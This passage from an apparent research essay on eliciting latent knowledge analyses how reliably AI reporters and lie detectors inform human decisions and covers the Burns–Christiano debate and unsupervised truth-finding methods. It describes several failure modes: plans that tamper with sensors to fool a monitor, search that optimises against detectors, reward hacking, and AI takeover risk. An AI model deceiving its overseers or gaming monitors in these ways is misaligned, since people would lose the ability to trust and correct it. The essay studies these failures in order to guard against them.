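There may be an easier way to get the knowledge. Christiano and colleagues note that people don't have to rediscover what the predictor learned, because they can study the predictor itself. They compare this to having the code of a simulation of our universe and enough computing power to run it. Working out the rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the code to familiar things might take "a mere few years". They don't expect anyone to have time to do this, and use the procedure only to define what a correct reporter would be. An inspector might carry it out for a model important enough to justify the wait, although the developers would probably have replaced that model several times by then.

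## Advising a human who decides

Advice informs a person's decision, such as whether to go ahead with a repair, whereas an audit judges a model. Advice is like an audit in that nobody trains a model on the reporter's answer, but like plan approval in that the answer helps determine what happens next. Which of the two a particular case is closer to depends on who proposed the options, how many were dropped before the person saw any, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

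Suppose an engineer sees three repair plans on a screen, with the reporter's opinion beside each. If her colleagues wrote the plans, nothing has selected them for fooling the reporter. If an AI system compared ten million plans and kept the three that the reporter rated highest, that search may already have selected plans that fool the reporter, and her choice among the three adds little protection. She can't tell from the screen which of these happened, so she has to ask how the plans were produced.

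### One plan that people drew up

Say the engineer looks after a bridge, and her colleagues propose to jack up the deck overnight to replace a worn bearing. An AI model forecasts the readings of the strain gauges, and she asks its reporter whether the work would crack a girder. Five in every 100 such plans would. She catches four of the five herself. The reporter catches 70 per cent of damaging plans and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of sound ones. If she drops any plan that she or the reporter objects to, and their misses are independent, the share of plans that go ahead and crack a girder is

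0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.003,

or 3 in 1,000, against 10 in 1,000 without the reporter.

It matters more here that the reporter's errors are independent of hers than that it is accurate. A human simulator would report what she already believes after seeing the forecast readings. It would miss the same plans she misses, so the figure would stay at 10 in 1,000, though she might think the reporter excellent because it agreed with her so often. A reporter that caught only 30 per cent of damaging plans, but whose misses were independent of hers, would bring the figure down to 7 in 1,000.

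The drawback is false alarms. If she passes every sound plan, 96 of every 100 plans pass her own check, and one of those is bad. The reporter will object to about ten of the 96, and roughly 14 in 15 of its objections will be wrong. Acting on every objection still makes sense if a cracked girder costs more than about 14 times as much as reworking a sound plan, which for a bridge it surely does. If a bad plan would cost less than that, she would do better to treat an objection as a reason to look again.

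### The first plan the reporter calls safe

Now an AI system proposes the repair plans, one after another. The engineer can't follow them, so she carries out the first one that the reporter calls safe. She still signs the order, but she relies only on the reporter's answer, so this is the same as plan approval.

Suppose the reporter is much better than before: it catches 99 per cent of damaging plans and never objects to a sound one. If a share b of the AI's proposals would do damage, the chance that the plan she carries out is one of them is

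0.01b / (0.01b + 1 − b).

| Share of proposals that would do damage | Average number of refusals before the first "safe" | Chance that the plan she carries out does damage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| 90% | 8 | 8% |
| 99% | 49 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 90 | 91% |

When sound plans are rare, the reporter rejects nearly every plan, and most of those it approves are bad ones it approved by mistake. This happens even though no model has been trained on its answers. She can treat a long run of refusals as a warning. If she stops after five refusals and calls in her colleagues, the chance of damage in the last row falls from 91 per cent to about 5 per cent, though she will usually end up without a plan.

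The table also makes the arrangement look better than it is, because it treats the proposals as random draws. An AI may well offer its cheapest plan first. In a 2023 interview with Filan, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, imagines a vault with five levers that cost $1 each to flip. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The other two only make the two sensors report a diamond. Getting both sensors to report a diamond costs $3 by building the wall and $2 by tampering, so a search for the cheapest plan finds the tampering.

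In the forum thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, the answer from ARC's side is that the same difficulty arises whether people train an AI on their judgments of its actions or search against a system that evaluates actions, so training is not the cause.

People can run such a search by hand. A contractor who revises a plan until the reporter no longer flags a problem will try perhaps 30 versions, far fewer than the vault would. But the contractor learns from each answer, so by the thirtieth version the reporter's answers have shaped the plan.

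### A decision that nobody can take back

Once the engineer has checked her colleagues' plan, the odds that it is sound are 95 to 1. The reporter answers "safe" for 90 per cent of sound plans and 30 per cent of damaging ones, so that answer triples the odds to 285 to 1. She should go ahead if the odds are better than the ratio of what she stands to lose to what she stands to gain. If the loss from a cracked girder would be 200 times the gain from the night's work, 95 to 1 is too low and 285 to 1 is enough, so even a mediocre reporter's answer changes her decision. If the bridge might fall with people on it, and the loss is 10,000 times the gain, both odds are far too low. She would need the same answer from four more reporters like this one, with all five making their errors independently.

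The arithmetic is the same for one decision as for 500, but over 500 someone can find out that the numbers were wrong. At odds of 285 to 1, she should expect fewer than two cracked girders in 500 such plans. If five crack, about as many as her own checking would have let through, she has reason to suspect that the reporter adds nothing. Someone who decides once has only the reporter's record on other cases, which people compiled from cases they could check. That record is least informative for an unprecedented decision. Retraining gradually reduces errors when stakes are low, but here it comes too late to help.

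Advice comes closest to needing what ARC asks for when a person faces a single irreversible decision with a great deal at stake. Even then she needs less than ARC asks for, because only one reporter has to be right about one question.

She can often make the decision less final, too. Her team could raise the deck by two millimetres, read the gauges and lower it again, and she needs far less assurance for that than for the full lift. In the thread about ARC's plans, the same correspondent writes that they would be happy with AI that gives people time and safety to work out what they want and meanwhile takes actions that "preserve option value".

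### Ignoring the tool and giving in to it

The figure of 3 in 1,000 assumes that the engineer listens to the reporter. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments that 1,229 people made with an AI's help, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was a deepfake. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time, and people disagreed with it in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. They mostly kept their first opinion and weren't good at judging when to change it.

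If the engineer acted on only 34 per cent of the reporter's correct objections, the damage rate would be about 7.6 in 1,000, and most of the benefit would be lost.

Radiologists have made the opposite mistake. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20, and the most experienced readers' from 82 to 46.

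The order of events may explain much of the difference. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. An engineer who writes down her own verdict before consulting the reporter should therefore be harder to mislead, though Berger and colleagues' figures suggest she will also be harder to correct.

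Their own proposal avoids asking anyone to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time, apparently because people and AI tended to make the same mistakes even when they judged separately.

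Advice about lying is further complicated because acting on it means accusing someone. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, had 2,040 people each judge one statement about somebody's weekend plans. Half of the statements in the pool were lies. Without help, 19 per cent of the judges called their statement a lie. This rose to 30 per cent when every judge saw the verdict of a lie detector that was right 67 per cent of the time. Judges who saw a "lie" verdict without asking for it followed it 40 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for those who had chosen to pay five pence for it, although the detector labelled nearly half of the honest writers' statements as lies. So how much engineers defer to the same reporter may depend on whether their company makes them look at its answers or lets them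 ask.

A more confident detector doesn't help. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people the verdicts of a simulated detector. People moved further away from an accusation when the detector was more confident. The better of two simulated detectors had an AUROC of 0.90 alone, and the people it advised reached 0.76. This reluctance may be weaker in the engineer's case, because a reporter that calls a repair plan unsafe accuses nobody of lying. It would matter if she were asking whether an AI system or a colleague had misled her.

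Agreement can mislead people as well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI's advice. Some also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not these assessments agreed, but people followed it more when they saw agreement. Seeing disagreement left their decisions unchanged. This weakens the hope that a person will notice when a reporter is only repeating what the camera shows. If the picture shows a diamond and the human simulator says there is one, the owner may take this for two pieces of evidence.

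Training the advisee may help a little. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 West Point cadets and 702 young members of the public an aircraft-identification task, with a second opinion from a human or AI adviser. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in testing. The public's rate hardly differed between the two conditions. The cadets also had more experience with AI, so military training may not be the cause. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course in using AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound suggestions.

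In all these experiments somebody knew the right answer, and in most of them the participants had their own evidence. An engineer who asks about a crack that no instrument shows directly has much less of it. People in her position may well defer more than these studies suggest, because they have little to check the answer against.

### An alarm that stops an action

Suppose an AI system now carries out the repairs by itself, and the reporter checks each action just before it happens and blocks any that it objects to. The engineer sees only the blocked actions and decides whether to allow them. Give her and the reporter the same error rates as for the colleagues' plan, and assume she can follow what the AI is doing. The share of actions that go ahead and do damage is

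0.05 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.022,

or 22 in 1,000. That is seven times as many as when she and the reporter both looked at every plan, and twice as many as if she had checked them all alone. What the reporter misses, nobody else looks at. In return, she has to examine only 13 actions in 100, which may be the only way to supervise a system that acts all day.

She may not examine those 13 very closely either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting took extra effort. If allowing a blocked action takes one click and refusing it takes a written explanation, she can expect to allow too many.

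Filan asked Xu what should happen after an alarm. Xu's standard answer, like Christiano's, is to shut the AI down and retrain it on the flagged case. If the world isn't changing too fast, Xu's other answer is that people can take their time inspecting each flagged case, add it to a list of permitted ones if it is harmless, and carry on. If the alarm has a million harmless cases to compare with, Xu expects a false alarm rate of around one in a million. A system that acts once a second would then be interrupted by a false alarm about every 12 days.

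How the reporter is being used depends on what happens after the alarm. The alarm is advice only if it alerts a person who then decides what to do. If the AI simply proposes another action, the alarm is a filter in a search, and the table of refusals applies. If developers retrain the AI on what the alarm caught, the verdict starts to shape a model.

Calling a person takes time, and the person has to be able to judge the case. Xu illustrates the difficulty with a meteor heading for Earth. An alarm for anything new would go off for both an unprecedented plan to deflect the meteor and a rebellion launched while people were distracted. In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, Christiano accepts that flagging a case and shutting the system down may not be enough when the stakes are high, because the shutdown could cause a catastrophe or nobody may be able to judge the flagged case.

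The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens during the delay it causes. The bridge has a safe default, because the engineer can close it to traffic until she has made up her mind. When a thief is already inside the vault, there is no safe way to wait, and if a false alarm blocks the only defence that would have worked, the owner loses the diamond.

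## Where ARC and the empirical researchers disagree

ARC's breaker could probably defeat every lie detector and activation oracle built so far, but researchers continue to build them. The two sides may plan to use the answers differently, or they may expect neural networks to learn different things. They argued about this at the end of 2022, after Collin Burns, a PhD student at Berkeley, described a way to find what a language model represents as true without using human labels.

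### What Burns wanted

Burns wanted language models to be honest even when they know much more than people, and was willing to use the ELK report's definition of honesty. His example is a future model trained to predict news articles from their dates of publication. If it could predict articles that nobody had written yet, it would have to know a great deal about the world, and nobody knows how to get that knowledge out of it. A model trained to say what human judges believe would either keep to claims the judges can check or repeat their mistakes.

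In a talk on the ELK report, Christiano argued that eliciting latent knowledge would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely, even if it worked only in the most straightforward cases.

Burns described his view as "non-worst-case". He thought it would help, and might be necessary, to rely on patterns that happen to hold in trained networks. Networks tend to learn features useful for their task, such as whether a text is positive or negative. They often store such a feature as a direction in their activations, so a weighted sum of the activations can recover it. Burns expected truth to be stored in a similar way. He also assumed that the model would not try to hide its representations. ARC's breaker can describe a predictor with none of these properties.

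Burns worried that much theoretical work on alignment was ungrounded or intractable, and that much empirical work would not carry over to models that know more than people. He thought methods without human labels could avoid both problems. People can't reliably label questions that are too hard for them, so a reporter that depends on labels can't be trained on those questions. A method that never used labels has no obvious reason to work differently on them, so its success on easy questions is some evidence that it will work on hard ones.

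### A statement and its negation

Burns and three colleagues presented contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The method uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
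2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Rescale the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, so that the two groups no longer differ just because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No".
4. Train a small probe that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true. Call the results p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

The probe never sees a correct answer. Training adjusts it to minimise, over all the questions,

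[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always answered 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term penalises a probe that commits to neither answer. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25. The method's final probability for "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case.

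Averaged over the original tests, the method was right about 71 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for simply asking the model. Even that figure depended partly on the correct answers. Swapping "true" and "false" doesn't change the loss, so the experimenters used the correct answers to choose whichever reading scored better, which meant the method could never do worse than chance. Burns also reported that it kept working when a prompt misled the model into answering wrongly, though only one of the six models was noticeably misled.

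These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. At the time, Burns had not been sure that anyone could beat chance without labels. He said the work did not show that people could separate what a model believes from what a human would say, recover knowledge that no human has, or catch a model trying to deceive them.

### Other features that pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency test doesn't pick out knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, for example whether it contains the letter z, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gets a loss of

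[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0,

which is as good as any probe can do. "What a human would answer" is also a yes-or-no property, so the human simulator and the direct translator both score perfectly, just as they do in ARC's baseline. The theorem says only that such probes exist. A simple probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may not find them.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google tested what probes learn in training. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. With the language model Chinchilla, probes that had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones then did no better than chance. In many runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, contrast-consistent search sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

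In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes learned Alice's opinion and ignored the review. In a subtler version, Alice labelled the topics of texts correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search gave her wrong answers about companies, although two standard clustering methods mostly gave the right ones.

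The tests are artificial, and a model trained to follow instructions gave an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe might have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than her opinion. But they show that the method finds whichever feature is most prominent, which may not be the truth.

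Burns had expected a problem of this kind. He thought a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, such as what the model itself believes and what a human would say, so researchers could list them all and would then need perhaps one to three more bits of information to choose between them. Even ten bits, enough to tell 1,024 candidates apart, seemed manageable to him. Very hard questions could provide one clue, because the human feature should be around 50 per cent on them, while the model's own belief should be confident.

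That clue fails on the tenth theft, where a human who sees the recording is confident but wrong. One reader of Burns's proposal made the same objection more generally, arguing that people who think they have all the relevant facts will be confident even when someone is deceiving them.

The number of candidates may also be much larger than Burns hoped. Farquhar and colleagues think that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and that all of these beliefs will satisfy the consistency rules. Another reader pointed out that a probe can also combine groups of facts in different ways. If a model stores ten groups of facts separately, a probe can reverse its answers on any combination of them and still give every statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one. Ten groups therefore produce 1,024 candidates, and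 100 groups would produce about 10³⁰.

### How simply networks store the truth

The most detailed reply to Burns is almost certainly by Christiano, because Burns's answer to it mentions "your current thinking on ELK". Christiano mostly agreed with Burns. He wrote that if a network stores truth in a simple enough way, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report, and extracting the model's beliefs should be fairly easy. He didn't think it mattered much whether people used labels, because a supervised method that penalises complicated reporters needs the same assumption.

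Christiano, a theorist, was more optimistic about the problem of other truth-like features than the experimenters Farquhar and colleagues were a year later. He thought stricter consistency checks would rule out these features if the truth had a very simple representation.

Christiano worried more about models that understand things no human has written about. A language model learns from human text, which gives it a reason to connect its knowledge to sentences people might write. It was much less clear to him why a model would keep a simple record of whether a sentence is true once its knowledge went beyond that text. This is the main reason to doubt experiments on existing models. Burns thought the models of 2022 might represent roughly what a human would call true and nothing more. A probe that reads this feature is a human simulator, but it will look like a direct translator as long as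 people know the answers.

Some experiments might still help. Christiano wanted to know whether the methods would work on programs that play Go, which can play far better than people and never learned from true sentences in ordinary language. Burns said he was working on that kind of test. Christiano also read the original results more cautiously than Burns did. The method had closed about half of the gap between asking the model and training a probe on correct labels, but Christiano found this hard to interpret because labels may also teach a probe what the task is.

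Burns and Christiano put slightly different odds on the hypothesis that future models will represent truth simply enough for us to find it. Burns gave it 75 to 80 per cent, counting cases where developers had to adjust the model a little, and guessed that Christiano might say 60. Christiano had said only that it was more likely than not, at least for some time after models pass human level, and that testing it was a key priority. He thought that what would have to happen for all of Burns's approaches to fail "just seems kind of crazy", and called his focus on those failures "more of a subtle methodological decision".

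Christiano thought that Burns was probably right about networks but chose to study the other cases anyway, which is the clearest sign that the worst-case demand isn't a forecast. A 60 per cent chance of success leaves a 40 per cent chance of failure, and Burns's own estimate leaves 20 to 25 per cent. Burns preferred to make progress on the likely case.

### Optimising against the answers

Burns shared ARC's goal of honest superhuman models but rejected its worst-case standard, so the goal alone can't determine the standard. But the same goal allows different uses of the answers, and the use could still explain the standard. Another reader told Burns it was a pity to rely on incidental regularities, because the solution probably wouldn't be robust enough "to optimize against". This reader thought the risk that people might train against the answers was quite important, more so than the risk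 that a model might manipulate its own thoughts to fool the method. A fragile method could still be a useful test, as long as nobody applied "too many bits of optimization" to it. Choosing the best of two plans applies one bit, the best of 1,000 about ten, and the best of a billion about thirty.

Burns agreed that his proposal couldn't withstand this in its current form. But he replied that even without any optimisation, it might give people something like an honest superhuman oracle, which they could use to find a more robust solution. He had ideas for extending the method, but thought the simpler problem was worth solving first.

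An oracle that answers questions would be used for advice, which needs much less than ARC asks for. Burns's standard is lower partly because he wanted to start there. He hadn't ruled out training, though. When another reader asked how the method could handle open-ended answers, he suggested training a model to write text that people find useful and that a method like his would judge correct. The method's verdict would then be a training signal, but he didn't ask for a method with no plausible failure when he raised the idea.

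Empirical researchers who distinguish between a detector's uses usually ask more of it when it is used in training. Cooney and colleagues' weak hope, for instance, is about auditing, and they warn that their results may be too favourable because nobody had trained the models against the detectors. But these researchers' demand applies to one finished reporter, while ARC's covers every way training could turn out.

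One of Burns's readers proposed a way to make the method safer as a training signal. A detector would look for any prominent, consistent point of view in the network that classifies an outcome differently from obviously good ones. If the human simulator labels the diamond safe and the direct translator labels it stolen, the detector raises the alarm without identifying which is which. Developers could then subtract a large penalty for alarms from the reward. The proposal resembles ARC's advice to distrust an action if any of many reporters flags it.

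The drawback is false alarms, and there could be many if Farquhar and colleagues are right. A model trained on many conspiracy theories may well represent the view of somebody who thinks every security camera is rigged. If that view counts as prominent, no plan will pass. If developers raise the prominence threshold to exclude it, they may also exclude the direct translator.

### Training an assistant without labels

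About two and a half years after the exchange, Burns and other researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, did use unsupervised labels to train a model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) replaced the probe with a search for a set of labels that make sense together.

Suppose the task is to say whether one kind of behaviour is more harmless than another. A model that has labelled "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true will find it easy to predict that "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is also true. The method scores a set of labels y₁, y₂ and so on by how well the model can predict each label from all the others,

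Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples),

and subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as calling A better than B and B better than A. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score.

The researchers then trained or prompted models with these labels and compared them with models given other labels. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

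| Task | Trained or prompted with external labels | Labels from the search | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 80.5 | 79.7 | – |

The external labels were the benchmarks' own answers, except in the third row, where they came from crowd workers. The last row matters most for ARC's problem. Five human annotators were right only 60 per cent of the time, so a reporter that imitated them could not have come close to 80 per cent. The model had information that the annotators lacked, and the search extracted it without anyone supplying an answer. This is the best evidence so far for Burns's side, but the task is still very different from the transistor attack,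 because everybody understands the question and human writing is full of clues to the answer.

Wen and colleagues also tested their method on a task where they expected it to fail. They defined a better poem as one that mentions the sun, and the method did no better than chance because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. The method can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model, and "the diamond really is there, whatever the camera shows" might not be prominent enough. Their "worst-case initialisation" is a much narrower test than ARC's. They started the search with labels that were all wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately.

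Finally, they used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The search labelled 5,000 pairs of answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to score the assistant over 250,000 training episodes. On average, the assistant matched one trained in the same way on production-grade human labels. It scored better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

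So developers can train on a reward from a method with known failures and still get a normal assistant. But the judge was another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so any mistake it shared with the unsupervised reward model would not have lowered the assistant's score. The paper doesn't test whether the assistant learned to exploit such mistakes, as Cundy and Gleave's models did. Wen and colleagues say people would still have to check whether the model understands an instruction the way they meant it.

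*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when this kind of method works. The search favours labels that are easy to describe using the pretrained model, and it succeeds when the model's prior closely matches the process that produced the true answers. The paper adds that the whole procedure is only semi-supervised, because it includes pretraining.

In ARC's view, this leaves the original problem unsolved. Suppose 100 questions are too hard for people, and the model gives each label a probability of 90 per cent if the set follows human opinion and 80 per cent if it follows the truth. The human set as a whole is then (0.9/0.8)^100, or about 130,000, times more likely, so the search will choose it. The model's predictions come mostly from human writing, so a gap in that direction is plausible, though the result on bloggers shows it doesn't always arise.

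### Christiano's return to ARC

Other empirical teams have moved further from ARC's approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced that they had shifted from ambitious attempts at reverse-engineering networks to more immediate safety problems, using experiments to measure progress. ARC's plan to explain networks mechanistically depends on something like the goal they set aside.

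Christiano, who had left ARC and worked on AI safety for the US government, returned to run ARC in 2026. His reasons, given in *returning to arc*, are about probabilities, not guarantees. He puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent. By "break down" he means that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. The methods are likely to fail together, because most of them depend on how models generalise from training or on people recognising malicious behaviour when someone points it out.

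One reader objected that the methods don't keep even current models aligned, so it makes no sense to talk about them scaling. Christiano answered that existing models won't take over and that developers could push the methods much harder. He thinks it's fairly likely that the methods could work in principle but that AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. He considers this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's.

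He presents ARC as the most promising single backup. He gives it about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years would cut the risk of a takeover by a relative couple of per cent, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6. He thinks most alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods. Empirical researchers have little reason to disagree with that division of effort.

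Christiano disagrees more sharply with the empirical researchers about whether researchers can wait for existing methods to fail and learn from the failure. He wouldn't bet on it. He argues that a model that hacks into another company's systems to earn a reward already shows the problem, and that a model that tried to take over a government would need nothing conceptually new. There may also be little time to learn. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Patel also reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

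ARC still plans to train models against its estimates of catastrophic risk, so those estimates need to withstand optimisation. Christiano sees one other group with a similar aim, the interpretability researchers who want explanations "strong enough that you could train against them". He thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training it. If ARC's bet is wrong, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
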